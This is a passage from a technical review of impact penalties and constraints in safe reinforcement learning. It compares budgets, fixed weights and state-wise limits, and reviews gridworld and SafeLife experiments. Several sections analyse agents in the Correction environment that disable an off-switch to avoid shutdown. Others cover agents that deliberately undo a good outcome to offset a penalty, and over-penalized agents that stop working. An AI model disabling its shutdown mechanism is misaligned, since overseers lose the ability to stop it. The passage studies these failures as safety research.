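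A budget also gives the agent no reason to do less damage than the budget allows. If plan A earned 7.01 instead of 10 and the budget were six cups, the robot would choose A over plan D, breaking two extra cups for 0.01 more reward. With a penalty, any λ above 0.005 would make D better than A.

A good fixed λ is easier to find when the impact measure clearly separates acceptable plans from catastrophic ones. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a reasonable plan earns 0.5 with an impact of 1, and every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10. The reasonable plan is better than doing nothing if λ is below 0.5. A catastrophic plan can be better than the reasonable one only if 1 − 10λ > 0.5 − λ, which requires λ below about 0.056. A designer who starts above 0.5 and halves λ after each trial will therefore test at least three values at which the agent does something useful and avoids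 catastrophe. If catastrophic plans can have an impact as low as 2, no value of λ is guaranteed to achieve both.

Another way to turn a budget into a penalty is to penalize only the excess. *CSPO* (2026) warns that this often requires very large weights, which can make training noisy and the agent too cautious. Suppose each unit of cost x brings 1 unit of reward, and the penalty above the budget B is ρ(x − B)². The agent then does best at x = B + 1/(2ρ), so it exceeds the budget for any finite ρ. A penalty of ρ(x − B) above the budget keeps the agent exactly at B if ρ is above 1, but this penalty is not smooth at B.

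A fixed weight can still be useful when the designer understands the environment well. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) keeps the weight λ fixed and derives a formula, specific to its environment, that converts a hard cap on the cost into a guaranteed bound on true performance. The fixed weight does not impose such a cap, and the paper leaves hard-constraint methods to future work.

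### What a budget allows

A budget limits one number, and very different patterns of harm can produce the same number. With γ = 0.99, each row of this table uses up a budget of exactly 10, apart from rounding:

| Costs | How often |
|---|---|
| 0.1 at every step, forever | Every episode |
| 10 at step 0 | Every episode |
| 74.6 at step 200 | Every episode |
| 100 at step 0 | One episode in ten |
| 746 at step 200 | One episode in ten |

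A budget on the expected discounted sum of penalties lets the agent offset a high penalty at one step with low penalties at others, and a very harmful episode with harmless ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent can also cause about 7.5 times as much harm at step 200 as at the start for the same share of the budget, because 1/0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.46.

Averaging over episodes can even make a budget less safe than a fixed λ. Suppose the reasonable plan earns 0.5 with an impact of 1, and a catastrophic plan earns 1 with an impact of 10. With a budget of 1.9, the best policy chooses the catastrophic plan in one episode out of ten, which raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.55. An agent with a fixed λ of 0.2 would never choose it. The designer can avoid this by setting the budget at 1 or less, but then has to know the reasonable plan's impact quite precisely.

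The multiplier can't correct for a bad mixture of episodes either. Tetteh and Fleming note that two policies with the same mean cost produce the same update of λ, however differently they distribute that cost across episodes. A Lagrange multiplier pushes a neural-network policy towards the budget but doesn't guarantee that the policy meets it, even on average. In their navigation tests of standard methods, only one of the nine reported combinations of method and task had a mean cost within the limit of 25, and the others averaged between 47 and 87.

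One way to apply the budget to each episode is to tell the agent how much of it is left. In the version that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the state includes a balance that starts at 1 and falls by c_t/B at every step. Once the balance is negative, the agent receives a negative reward instead of the task reward. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a variant in which the agent receives no penalty until its accumulated cost exceeds the budget, and is then penalized for the whole accumulated cost. With a budget of 25 and no discounting, an agent whose accumulated cost rises from 24.9 to 25.1 receives a penalty of 25.1λ in one step. According to the paper, this jump is awkward for the agent's value estimates, which have to reproduce it.

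### A limit at every step

A state-wise constraint requires c_t ≤ L at every step t. If it holds, the discounted total can't exceed L/(1 − γ), which is the total for a deviation of L that lasts forever. A limit of (1 − γ)B at each step therefore keeps the total within a budget of B. With γ = 0.99 and B = 10, that limit is 0.1.

The reverse guarantee is much weaker. Since costs are never negative, a budget of B implies only that the expected cost at step t is at most B/γᵗ. This bound is 10 at step 0, a hundred times the limit of 0.1, and rises to 74.6 at step 200.

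As with penalties, the result depends on whether the designer limits changes or levels. In the two-vase world, a limit of 0.6 on changes lets the agent break both vases one after the other, while the same limit on levels prevents it from breaking the second.

Researchers use "state-wise" or "step-wise" for several different guarantees. The table gives a pattern that satisfies each one, assuming there are no other costs.

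| Limit | Pattern that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The expected maximum is at most 1 | A cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 |
| The 95th percentile of the maximum is at most 1 | A cost of any size in four episodes out of 100 |
| The mean cost of every action is at most 1 | Actions that each have a 1% chance of a cost of 100 |
| The probability of ever exceeding 1 is at most 1% | A cost of any size in one episode out of 100 |
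| No step in any episode exceeds 1 | A cost of 1 at every step |

The constraint in the third row is weaker than it looks, because an agent that takes such an action 100 times has a 63% chance of causing a cost of 100 at least once.

### What recent methods guarantee

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDPO*, combine a budget with a state-wise limit for robot hands. They replace a limit on the expected cost at each step with a stricter limit on the expected maximum, which they compute by treating each increase in the running maximum as a cost. They prove that meeting this stricter limit also guarantees staying within a budget B if the limit is at most (1 − γ)B. Their experiments use γ = 0.998, a budget of 35 and a state-wise limit of 1, far above the 0.07 that the proof requires. The budget and the state-wise limit are therefore separate constraints in these experiments, and a hand that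 stayed at the state-wise limit would use up an undiscounted budget of 35 in 35 steps.

During training, their program first improves the policy for reward alone, then corrects it for both kinds of penalty, with a separate weight for each. It raises the state-wise weight when the 95th percentile of recent episodes' maxima exceeds the limit, so the worst 5% of episodes can be arbitrarily bad without affecting that weight. The agent's estimates of future penalties also use the discount of 0.998, so a new maximum 200 steps ahead counts for only 67% of its size. This brings back a mild incentive to delay penalties.

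Zhou and colleagues compared the method with three existing methods, which they adapted to both limits, on five simulated tasks, including grasping. Their method had similar or higher success rates and generally kept episode costs below or close to the budget. Some of the other methods met the budget but still had notable violations at single steps. Their own method did the same in two tasks when they removed its state-wise correction, because a brief violation adds little to an episode's total. When they kept only the state-wise correction, violations stayed low, but the agent learned more slowly and less steadily. This is fairly direct evidence that the two limits serve different purposes, though each result comes from only three training runs.

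*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) limits the mean cost of each action and doesn't let actions below the threshold offset those above it. If the threshold is 0.5 and two actions have mean costs of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is within the threshold, but the first action still counts as a violation of 0.4. The costs aren't given in advance, so the algorithm has to learn which actions are safe. An action is safe if its mean cost is within the threshold and every state it might lead to also has a safe action, so working backwards from the last step identifies the states from which the agent can stay safe.

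The agent can break the limit while it learns, but with high probability the total violation over K episodes grows at most roughly in proportion to √K. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound per episode falls to about a tenth. If every action above the threshold exceeds it by some minimum amount, the total grows far more slowly. These bounds cover environments with a finite number of states and actions, and Zuo and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic problems. They also show that limits can make learning easier, because ruling out unsafe actions may remove some of the randomness in the agent's rewards.

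The strictest aim is that no episode ever breaks the limit. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, pursue it with reachability analysis, which asks whether the agent can still avoid every future violation. Let h(s) be positive when state s breaks the limit. The safety value V(s) is the largest h that the agent will encounter from s onwards if it does its best to keep h low, and it satisfies

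V(s) = max(h(s), V(s′))

where s′ is the next state after the safest action. A car five metres from a wall has not hit anything, but if it needs ten metres to stop, its V is already positive.

While V is zero or below, the agent pursues reward using only actions it estimates to be safe. Once V is positive, no policy can prevent a violation, and the agent tries to minimize the worst one. The recursion assumes a predictable environment, for the same reason that the simple recursion for a maximum does.

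Li and colleagues compared their method with four others on two tasks in which a simulated robot has to move without exceeding a speed limit. The cost is the number of steps above the limit, and the results are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Aim | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | No violations | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |
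| RESPO | No violations | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| RAC | No violations | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| ALGD | Mean cost of 25 or less | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| CAL | Mean cost of 25 or less | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |

The new method had the lowest cost in both tasks, but the table doesn't show that aiming to stay within the limit at every step is enough to achieve it. RAC had the same aim, and two of its five HalfCheetah runs broke the speed limit at almost every step. The new method also had violations in some Swimmer episodes, where its average cost was 0.5. Its guarantee would hold if the safety values were exact, but the agent learns them from experience, and Li and colleagues say it is hard to know how large the errors are.

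Another approach gives each state its own multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single λ tends to make an agent too timid in safe places and too bold near hazards. They train a neural network to output λ(s) for each state, with the target

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

where F(s) is the discounted number of future violations from s, and ρ is a positive factor. Earlier multiplier networks made training unstable. The multiplier reacts late to changes in the policy, so it is first too low and then too high, and the network spreads each error to neighbouring states. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on the square of the violation, which responds immediately, and fit the network to the target above instead of adjusting it by small steps in the direction of the violation.

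They compared the method with seven others on eight simulated tasks, with five training runs each. It had the best overall balance of reward and cost, and its training fluctuated much less than the earlier multiplier network's. Their proof of convergence assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy and cost is a convex one, which is rarely true with neural networks.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the probability of any violation during an episode at or below a chosen δ. They show how a budget can achieve this. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the undiscounted budget is δ, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed this number, so it is also at most δ. But the budget is stricter than necessary. An agent that takes 50 unsafe steps in 1% of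 episodes and none in the rest meets a 1% limit on probability, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, which is over the budget of 0.01.

Discounting weakens the guarantee. For an episode of n steps, with the budget scaled to match the discounting, the bound on the probability becomes

δ · (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾)/n

With 500 steps and δ = 1%, this is about 1.3% for γ = 0.999 and about 30% for γ = 0.99. A designer can restore the original δ by tightening the budget, which makes the agent more cautious.

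Mestres and colleagues used this kind of budget to train a humanoid robot to walk, crawl and squat, and a small drone to avoid obstacles, then ran the policies on real machines. Imposing the limit on probability directly tended to stall learning, perhaps because the signal was sparse. In the squatting task, their method produced fewer violations than a standard Lagrange method and earned a similar reward. An ordinary algorithm with a fixed penalty did about as well when its weight was right, but the right weight varied greatly between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. They also proved a bound on violations during training, although the experiments did not meet some of its assumptions, such as the required number of trial runs.

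### What strict limits cost

A stricter limit usually reduces reward. In a quadrotor task, Li and colleagues let the agent consider 32 candidate actions instead of 8 when it judged whether a state was safe. This eliminated all observed violations, but the aircraft ended up farther from its target. Zhang and colleagues relaxed their limit from F(s) ≤ 0 to F(s) ≤ 0.1 to keep the agent from becoming too cautious. The relaxed limit allows a 10% chance of one immediate violation. It also allows a guaranteed violation 230 steps away, because discounting reduces it to 0.99²³⁰, just under 0.1, but F(s) will rise above the limit as the agent gets closer.

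Strict constraints can also fail to make an agent safer. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches without success in dense fields of hazards, including the remaining-budget method and a form of reachability analysis. They suggest that the hazards may occupy places the robot has to cross, so penalizing it for entering them would also discourage it from doing the task.

A strict limit on an impact measure can rule out the task, just as a ban on irreversible change would forbid making an omelette. The agent may also break the limit whatever it does. With the starting-state baseline, for example, a customer who eats the sushi can push the deviation over the limit.

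The same problem can arise after an accident. If the penalty is on levels and the agent breaks something it can't mend, the deviation may stay above the limit for the rest of the episode. The constraint alone then can't rank the agent's remaining actions, since all of them violate it. Li and colleagues' recovery rule can, but because it is a maximum over time, it discourages only harm that would raise the worst level.

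## What experiments in small environments show

Published experiments on impact penalties have mostly varied the baseline and the deviation measure. They have not varied how penalties are combined over time. The agent receives a penalty at each step, and the return includes the discounted sum of these penalties. The results are therefore good evidence about incentives such as the one to put the vase back, but almost no evidence about whether a maximum over time would work better than a sum.

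### Sushi, Vase and Box

In a later version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties in three gridworlds called Sushi, Vase and Box. The first two are the conveyor-belt environments described earlier. Box resembles the puzzle game Sokoban and comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments. The researchers combined three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) with three measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility). For the two reachability measures, they set γ_r to either 0.99 or 1. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they counted either losses alone or both losses and gains.

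The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every action in every state. Each trained for 10,000 episodes. The share of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 9,000 episodes and stayed at zero for the last 1,000. A performance function hidden from the agent scored the result. After scaling, a score of 1 means the best behaviour and 0 means the unsafe behaviour that the environment was built to provoke. The published scores are averages over 20 training runs that differ only in their random seeds.

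Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each environment and kept the one with the best hidden score. This makes every penalty look better than it would in practice, where a designer has no hidden score to tune against. Failures are therefore more informative than successes, because a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights worked, while a score of 1 means only that at least one did.

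The table gives the main results. "Good" stands for a score at or near 1.

| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, starting state | 0 | Good | Good |
| Relative reachability, inaction, γ_r = 0.99 | Good | 0 | Good |
| Relative reachability, inaction, γ_r = 1, losses only | Good | Good | Good |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | Good | Good | Good |
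| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | Good | Good | 0 |

Only Box tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect. An agent without a penalty already does well in Sushi and Vase, and those two environments test whether the penalty itself causes bad behaviour.

In Vase, after the agent has rescued the vase, the vase in the inaction baseline falls off the belt and breaks. Suppose the agent would need four steps to put its own vase back and let it break too. With γ_r = 0.99, the reachability of the baseline state is 1 from the baseline itself and 0.99⁴ = 0.961 from the agent's current state. Relative reachability counts the difference, 0.039, as a loss (before averaging it with the other states). The agent loses no reward by moving, so even this small penalty is enough to make it destroy the vase.

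With γ_r = 1, both reachabilities are 1 and the loss is zero, so the agent has nothing to offset. If the measure also counts gains, rescuing the vase still counts as a deviation, and agents with those penalties put the vase back. The exception was discounted attainable utility with losses only, which avoided offsetting some of the time. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to training that had not converged.

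In Box, the short route leaves the box stuck in a corner, while the longer one pushes it to the right. After the longer route, the agent can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting arrangement. Unreachability is therefore 1, its highest possible value, after either push. Raising λ increases the penalty for both pushes equally, and since the agent loses 1 point per step, it favors the short route. Relative reachability gives the corner a higher deviation, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

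Combining the penalties differently over time would not make the unreachability measure work here. The largest deviation in the episode is 1 on both routes, so taking the maximum can't distinguish them either.

Krakovna and colleagues call these environments simplistic and offer the results as a proof of concept. Their program computed reachability between all pairs of states and used a perfect model to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. The 2023 review *Low impact agency* warns that such simplified settings are tempting because they make the problem easier to understand, and says researchers should state which part of the problem they are assuming away.

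### Five environments for attainable utility

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds:

- Options is the box puzzle again.
- In Damage, a person paces back and forth across the agent's path, and the agent should not bump into them.
- In Correction, the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch, which it should leave alone.
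- Offset is the vase on the conveyor belt.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal or, in Offset, for rescuing the vase. A hidden score subtracts 2 for the side effect. By default, the penalty used 30 auxiliary reward functions with random values, γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. The agents learned the auxiliary values over 6,000 episodes. Most then chose their actions by planning nine steps ahead with a perfect model. A "model-free" version used only learned values and compared its action with a single idle step.

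Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. The full method, with a stepwise inaction baseline, rollouts and a penalty on gains as well as losses, behaved as intended in all five environments. The model-free version and a version that counted only losses each failed only Correction. The agent failed only Offset with the inaction baseline, but failed Correction and Interference with the starting-state baseline. Relative reachability, with discounting, an inaction baseline and λ = 0.2, failed Correction and Offset. An agent without a penalty failed Options, Damage and Correction.

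The Offset and Vase results agree, which is useful because two groups wrote the programs separately. But with a starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off-switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The weights may explain this difference. Krakovna and colleagues picked the best of eight, while Turner and colleagues used 0.67 and report that their agent leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1.

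The model-free agent fails Correction because it looks only one step ahead. For example, an auxiliary goal might pay 1 for every step the agent stays switched on. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch next and collect 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give 250. The 2020 essay *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes a fix that compares disabling the switch and then waiting four steps with waiting all five. The agent is off at the end of the second branch, so the penalty captures the full difference.

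A low γ caused a different problem by discouraging the agents from moving at all. If an auxiliary goal gives reward only in one distant cell, a step towards or away from that cell changes the goal's attainable value by roughly a fraction 1 − γ, which is 0.4% at γ = 0.996 but 10% at γ = 0.9. With λ = 0.67, the penalty for ten such steps would be about 0.03 at γ = 0.996 and 0.67 at γ = 0.9, compared with a reward of 1. The agents performed best in Options with γ near 0.996. Their performance declined as γ approached 1 because they needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

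These tests of γ don't isolate the effect of discounting penalties over time. The model-free agent used the same γ for its auxiliary goals and for its return, so every change in γ changed both the deviations and their weights.

In 2022, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli reran Options and Damage, but this time they gave the agent a new goal at step 10 and measured how much total reward it could collect. Over 1,000 random goals, the penalized agent did better than an ordinary agent for 78% of them in Options, but only 49% in Damage. They are unsure why Damage differs. When the new goal rewarded finishing the task and punished the side effect, the penalized agent led by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. When they reversed the sign of that goal, it trailed by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage.

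Those leads are large in large part because a penalty on levels is summed over time. A loss of 2 at every step forever adds up to 500 at γ = 0.996, so one stuck box explains nearly all of the difference. The comparison still supports the idea that the penalty keeps options open, at least in the Options environment. An agent that let gains cancel losses across the auxiliary goals ended up with the same policies as one that penalized both gains and losses.

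### How SafeLife scores side effects

SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019, is much larger. Its benchmark levels are 26-by-26 grids, and the agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns of live cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, and the benchmark measures how much the agent disturbs them.

The program does this once, after the episode ends. It runs the world for another 1,000 steps from the point where the agent left it. It also runs a copy in which the agent never acted, and records 1,000 states from the same point in time. For each run it works out how often each cell was green, which gives two maps of green density. The score is the earth mover's distance between them, which is the least work needed to turn one map into the other. Moving a green cell by n squares counts as tanh(n/5), or about 0.2 for one square, and adding or removing a green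 cell counts as 1. The published scores are this distance divided by the amount of green the agent could have disturbed.

The SafeLife score adds up damage across cells, but only in the final state. Because the simulation continues for 1,000 steps, the score includes damage that unfolds slowly. It leaves out any damage that the agent repairs before the end, however severe or prolonged. A penalty on the worst moment could therefore reduce the worst damage without improving an agent's SafeLife score.

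### Penalty weight and discount in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with the refundable penalty described earlier. Each table entry gives the share of the task completed, followed by the side effects on green patterns.

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no random growth | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.13 |
| Remove patterns, no random growth | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.12 |
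| Create patterns, random growth | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| Remove patterns, random growth | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

On levels without random growth, a penalty weight (λ) of 1 reduced side effects by 30–40% with a modest loss in task performance. On levels with random growth, the agents had almost stopped doing the task by the time the weight reached 1.5. These figures are averages over 100 levels, each played ten times, but apparently only one agent was trained per weight, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

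In the removal task with random growth, a penalty weight of 0.5 lowered side effects on green patterns from 0.28 to 0.23 but raised those on the randomly growing yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. In a navigation task, where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty weight of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% and did not improve safety.

*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated Weights & Biases article, describes finer sweeps over the penalty weight λ on levels with random growth. In the removal task, performance collapsed once λ passed about 0.35, and side effects fell only after that. No intermediate weight gave a good compromise, a danger that Lindner and colleagues describe for tuning in general. In the creation task, every agent had a lower combined score than one that does nothing, though the score weighted side effects heavily.

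For navigation, the sweep varied both γ and λ. The experimenters expected a higher γ to help agents find distant exits, but it had only a weak effect on the combined score, and λ mattered more. The agents did not reliably learn, at any setting, to walk through the yellow region instead of the fragile green one, even though new growth soon erases any disturbance in the yellow region.

This sweep comes closer than the others to testing a rule for adding up penalties over time, since γ sets how much later penalties count in the return. But the same γ also discounts the task reward. The agents also never learned to distinguish lasting from temporary damage, so the weak effect of γ is little evidence about whether discounting makes agents delay harm.

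### Attainable utility in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) replaced the penalty on changed cells with a penalty on changes in attainable utility. SafeLife has billions of states, so a reward function with a random value for each state would be too hard to learn. Instead, they trained a network to compress each view of the grid into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent 100,000 steps gathering views at random, a million learning the auxiliary values and 3.9 million on the task, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. They kept γ at 0.97 throughout.

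The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns, easy | About 75% | Similar |
| Create patterns, random growth | 39% | 11% higher |

The gain in reward is surprising, since it came from adding a penalty. The experimenters suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning. If so, the gain might disappear for an agent that already acted optimally.

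They also tried a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. In two of the tasks without random growth, it caused fewer side effects than attainable utility but earned less reward. Without random growth, the agent causes nearly every change to a green cell, so the penalty closely tracks the benchmark's own score. With random growth, the agent usually wandered around under this penalty without earning any reward.

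In a sweep over the final value of λ, the agent was, as usual, more cautious at 0.5 than at 0.1, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. In the gridworlds, using more auxiliary functions led to fewer side effects, but in SafeLife, four or eight unexpectedly did worse than one. The penalty is a mean over the functions, so adding more doesn't automatically increase it. The experimenters have no firm explanation for the SafeLife result.

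Most of these agents were tested on the same eight levels they trained on. Side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels, but they stayed below those of the agent without a penalty, even when every episode took place on a new level. This result is therefore stronger evidence for attainable utility than the gridworld results. It doesn't help in choosing between a sum and a maximum, because the return added up the penalties in every run.

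### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has mostly applied these penalties in new settings rather than comparing ways to add them up over time. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) applies them to agents meant to act altruistically, and Overman and Bayati (2026) apply them to the oversight of AI systems.

When Li and Shi (2026) trained language models on a penalty alone, the models did nothing useful. Li and Shi recommend pairing each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative, because an agent learns from a penalty only what to avoid. Without the credit, their agents learned more slowly and less steadily.

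*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) sets out a research agenda for groups of agents. Attainable utility preservation protects one agent's future options, whereas this agenda would protect a supervisor's ability to intervene as agents come to depend on one another. It proposes to compare four ways of governing such a group, with total shutdown as an extreme reference case. A shut-down group meets any limit on risk but fails any minimum standard of service. The same reference case would be useful in tests of a single agent.

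*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) gives the most direct comparison of aggregation rules, but for task rewards rather than side-effect penalties. Tang and colleagues compared the discounted sum, discounted maximum, minimum and mean by training agents in a three-by-four grid, with a small penalty for each step that varied by cell and a positive reward at the goal. With the maximum, the agent ignored the penalties along the way and favoured shorter paths. With the minimum, which corresponds to counting only the largest penalty, it became averse to risk. In a simulated moon landing, agents that maximized the minimum descended cautiously, while those that maximized the maximum fired their thrusters aggressively and were more likely to crash.

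These results confirm that the rule can change what an agent learns to do. They don't show how an impact penalty would behave, because Tang and colleagues apply each rule to rewards and costs together. An impact penalty with a maximum would still add up the task rewards and take the maximum only over the deviations.

### The missing comparison

No experiment found for this report compares agents trained on the sum of side-effect penalties over time with agents trained on the maximum, keeping the baseline and the measure fixed. The spacecraft test in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* comes close, but it penalizes the craft's own speed rather than a side effect. The gridworld tests of an exponential rule involve side effects, but that rule changes how the agent weighs its task against its total impact.

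An experimenter could not simply apply a maximum in the existing environments. In four of Turner and colleagues' five gridworlds, reaching the goal gives a scaled deviation of 1 because it ends the episode. Wedging the box or bumping into the person can hardly exceed that. Under a maximum, those side effects would add nothing to the penalty of an agent that goes on to reach the goal, so it would behave as if it had no penalty.

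Using the maximum instead of the sum would also change the result in Correction. With rollouts, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of about λ, and finishing the task incurs another λ. At λ = 0.67, the sum is 1.34, which exceeds the reward of 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The maximum is 0.67, which is less than the reward, so the agent would disable the switch and finish the task. The 2022 versions of Options and Damage, in which the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal, avoid this problem.

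The Vase environment also needs a change. When penalties are combined by taking their maximum, the agent neither gains nor loses by putting the vase back, because moving doesn't reduce its reward. A small negative reward for each step would break the tie.

A new environment could distinguish the rules more clearly. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor with ten vases in its way, one every four steps. It loses 1 point per step until it reaches the end, and going round a vase takes two extra steps. The episode lasts 60 steps, each broken vase is a deviation of 1, and nothing is discounted. The table shows how many vases the agent should break if it plans perfectly.

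| Rule | λ = 0.08 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | 10 | 0 |
| Largest change | 10 | 10 |
| Highest level | 10 | 0 |
| Sum of levels | 3 | 0 |

At λ = 3, the agent penalized for its largest change breaks all ten vases, while the other agents break none. The largest-change agent would start to spare vases only if λ were above 20. At λ = 0.08, the agent penalized for the sum of levels spares the first seven vases and breaks the last three, when few steps remain for the penalty to add up.

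Testing the discounted sum requires a way to delay harm without delaying the reward. An experimenter could let the agent clear a vase from its path by putting it on one of two conveyor belts. The vase falls off the nearer belt after 5 steps and off the farther one after 45, and the agent is penalized when the vase breaks. With γ = 0.97, choosing the farther belt reduces the discounted penalty from 0.86λ to 0.25λ, so a large enough λ would make the extra walk worthwhile. Without discounting, the agent should use the nearer belt under either a sum or a maximum.

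The experimenter should compute the best policies exactly before training agents, to tell a bad incentive from a failure to learn. Every agent should see the running maximum and the number of steps left, so that no rule gets an advantage from extra information. Each rule also needs its own sweep over λ, since the same weight is far stricter under one rule than under another. The scores should include the number of vases broken, the worst single step, how long the damage lasted and the task reward, because any one of these alone would favour the rule that penalizes it.
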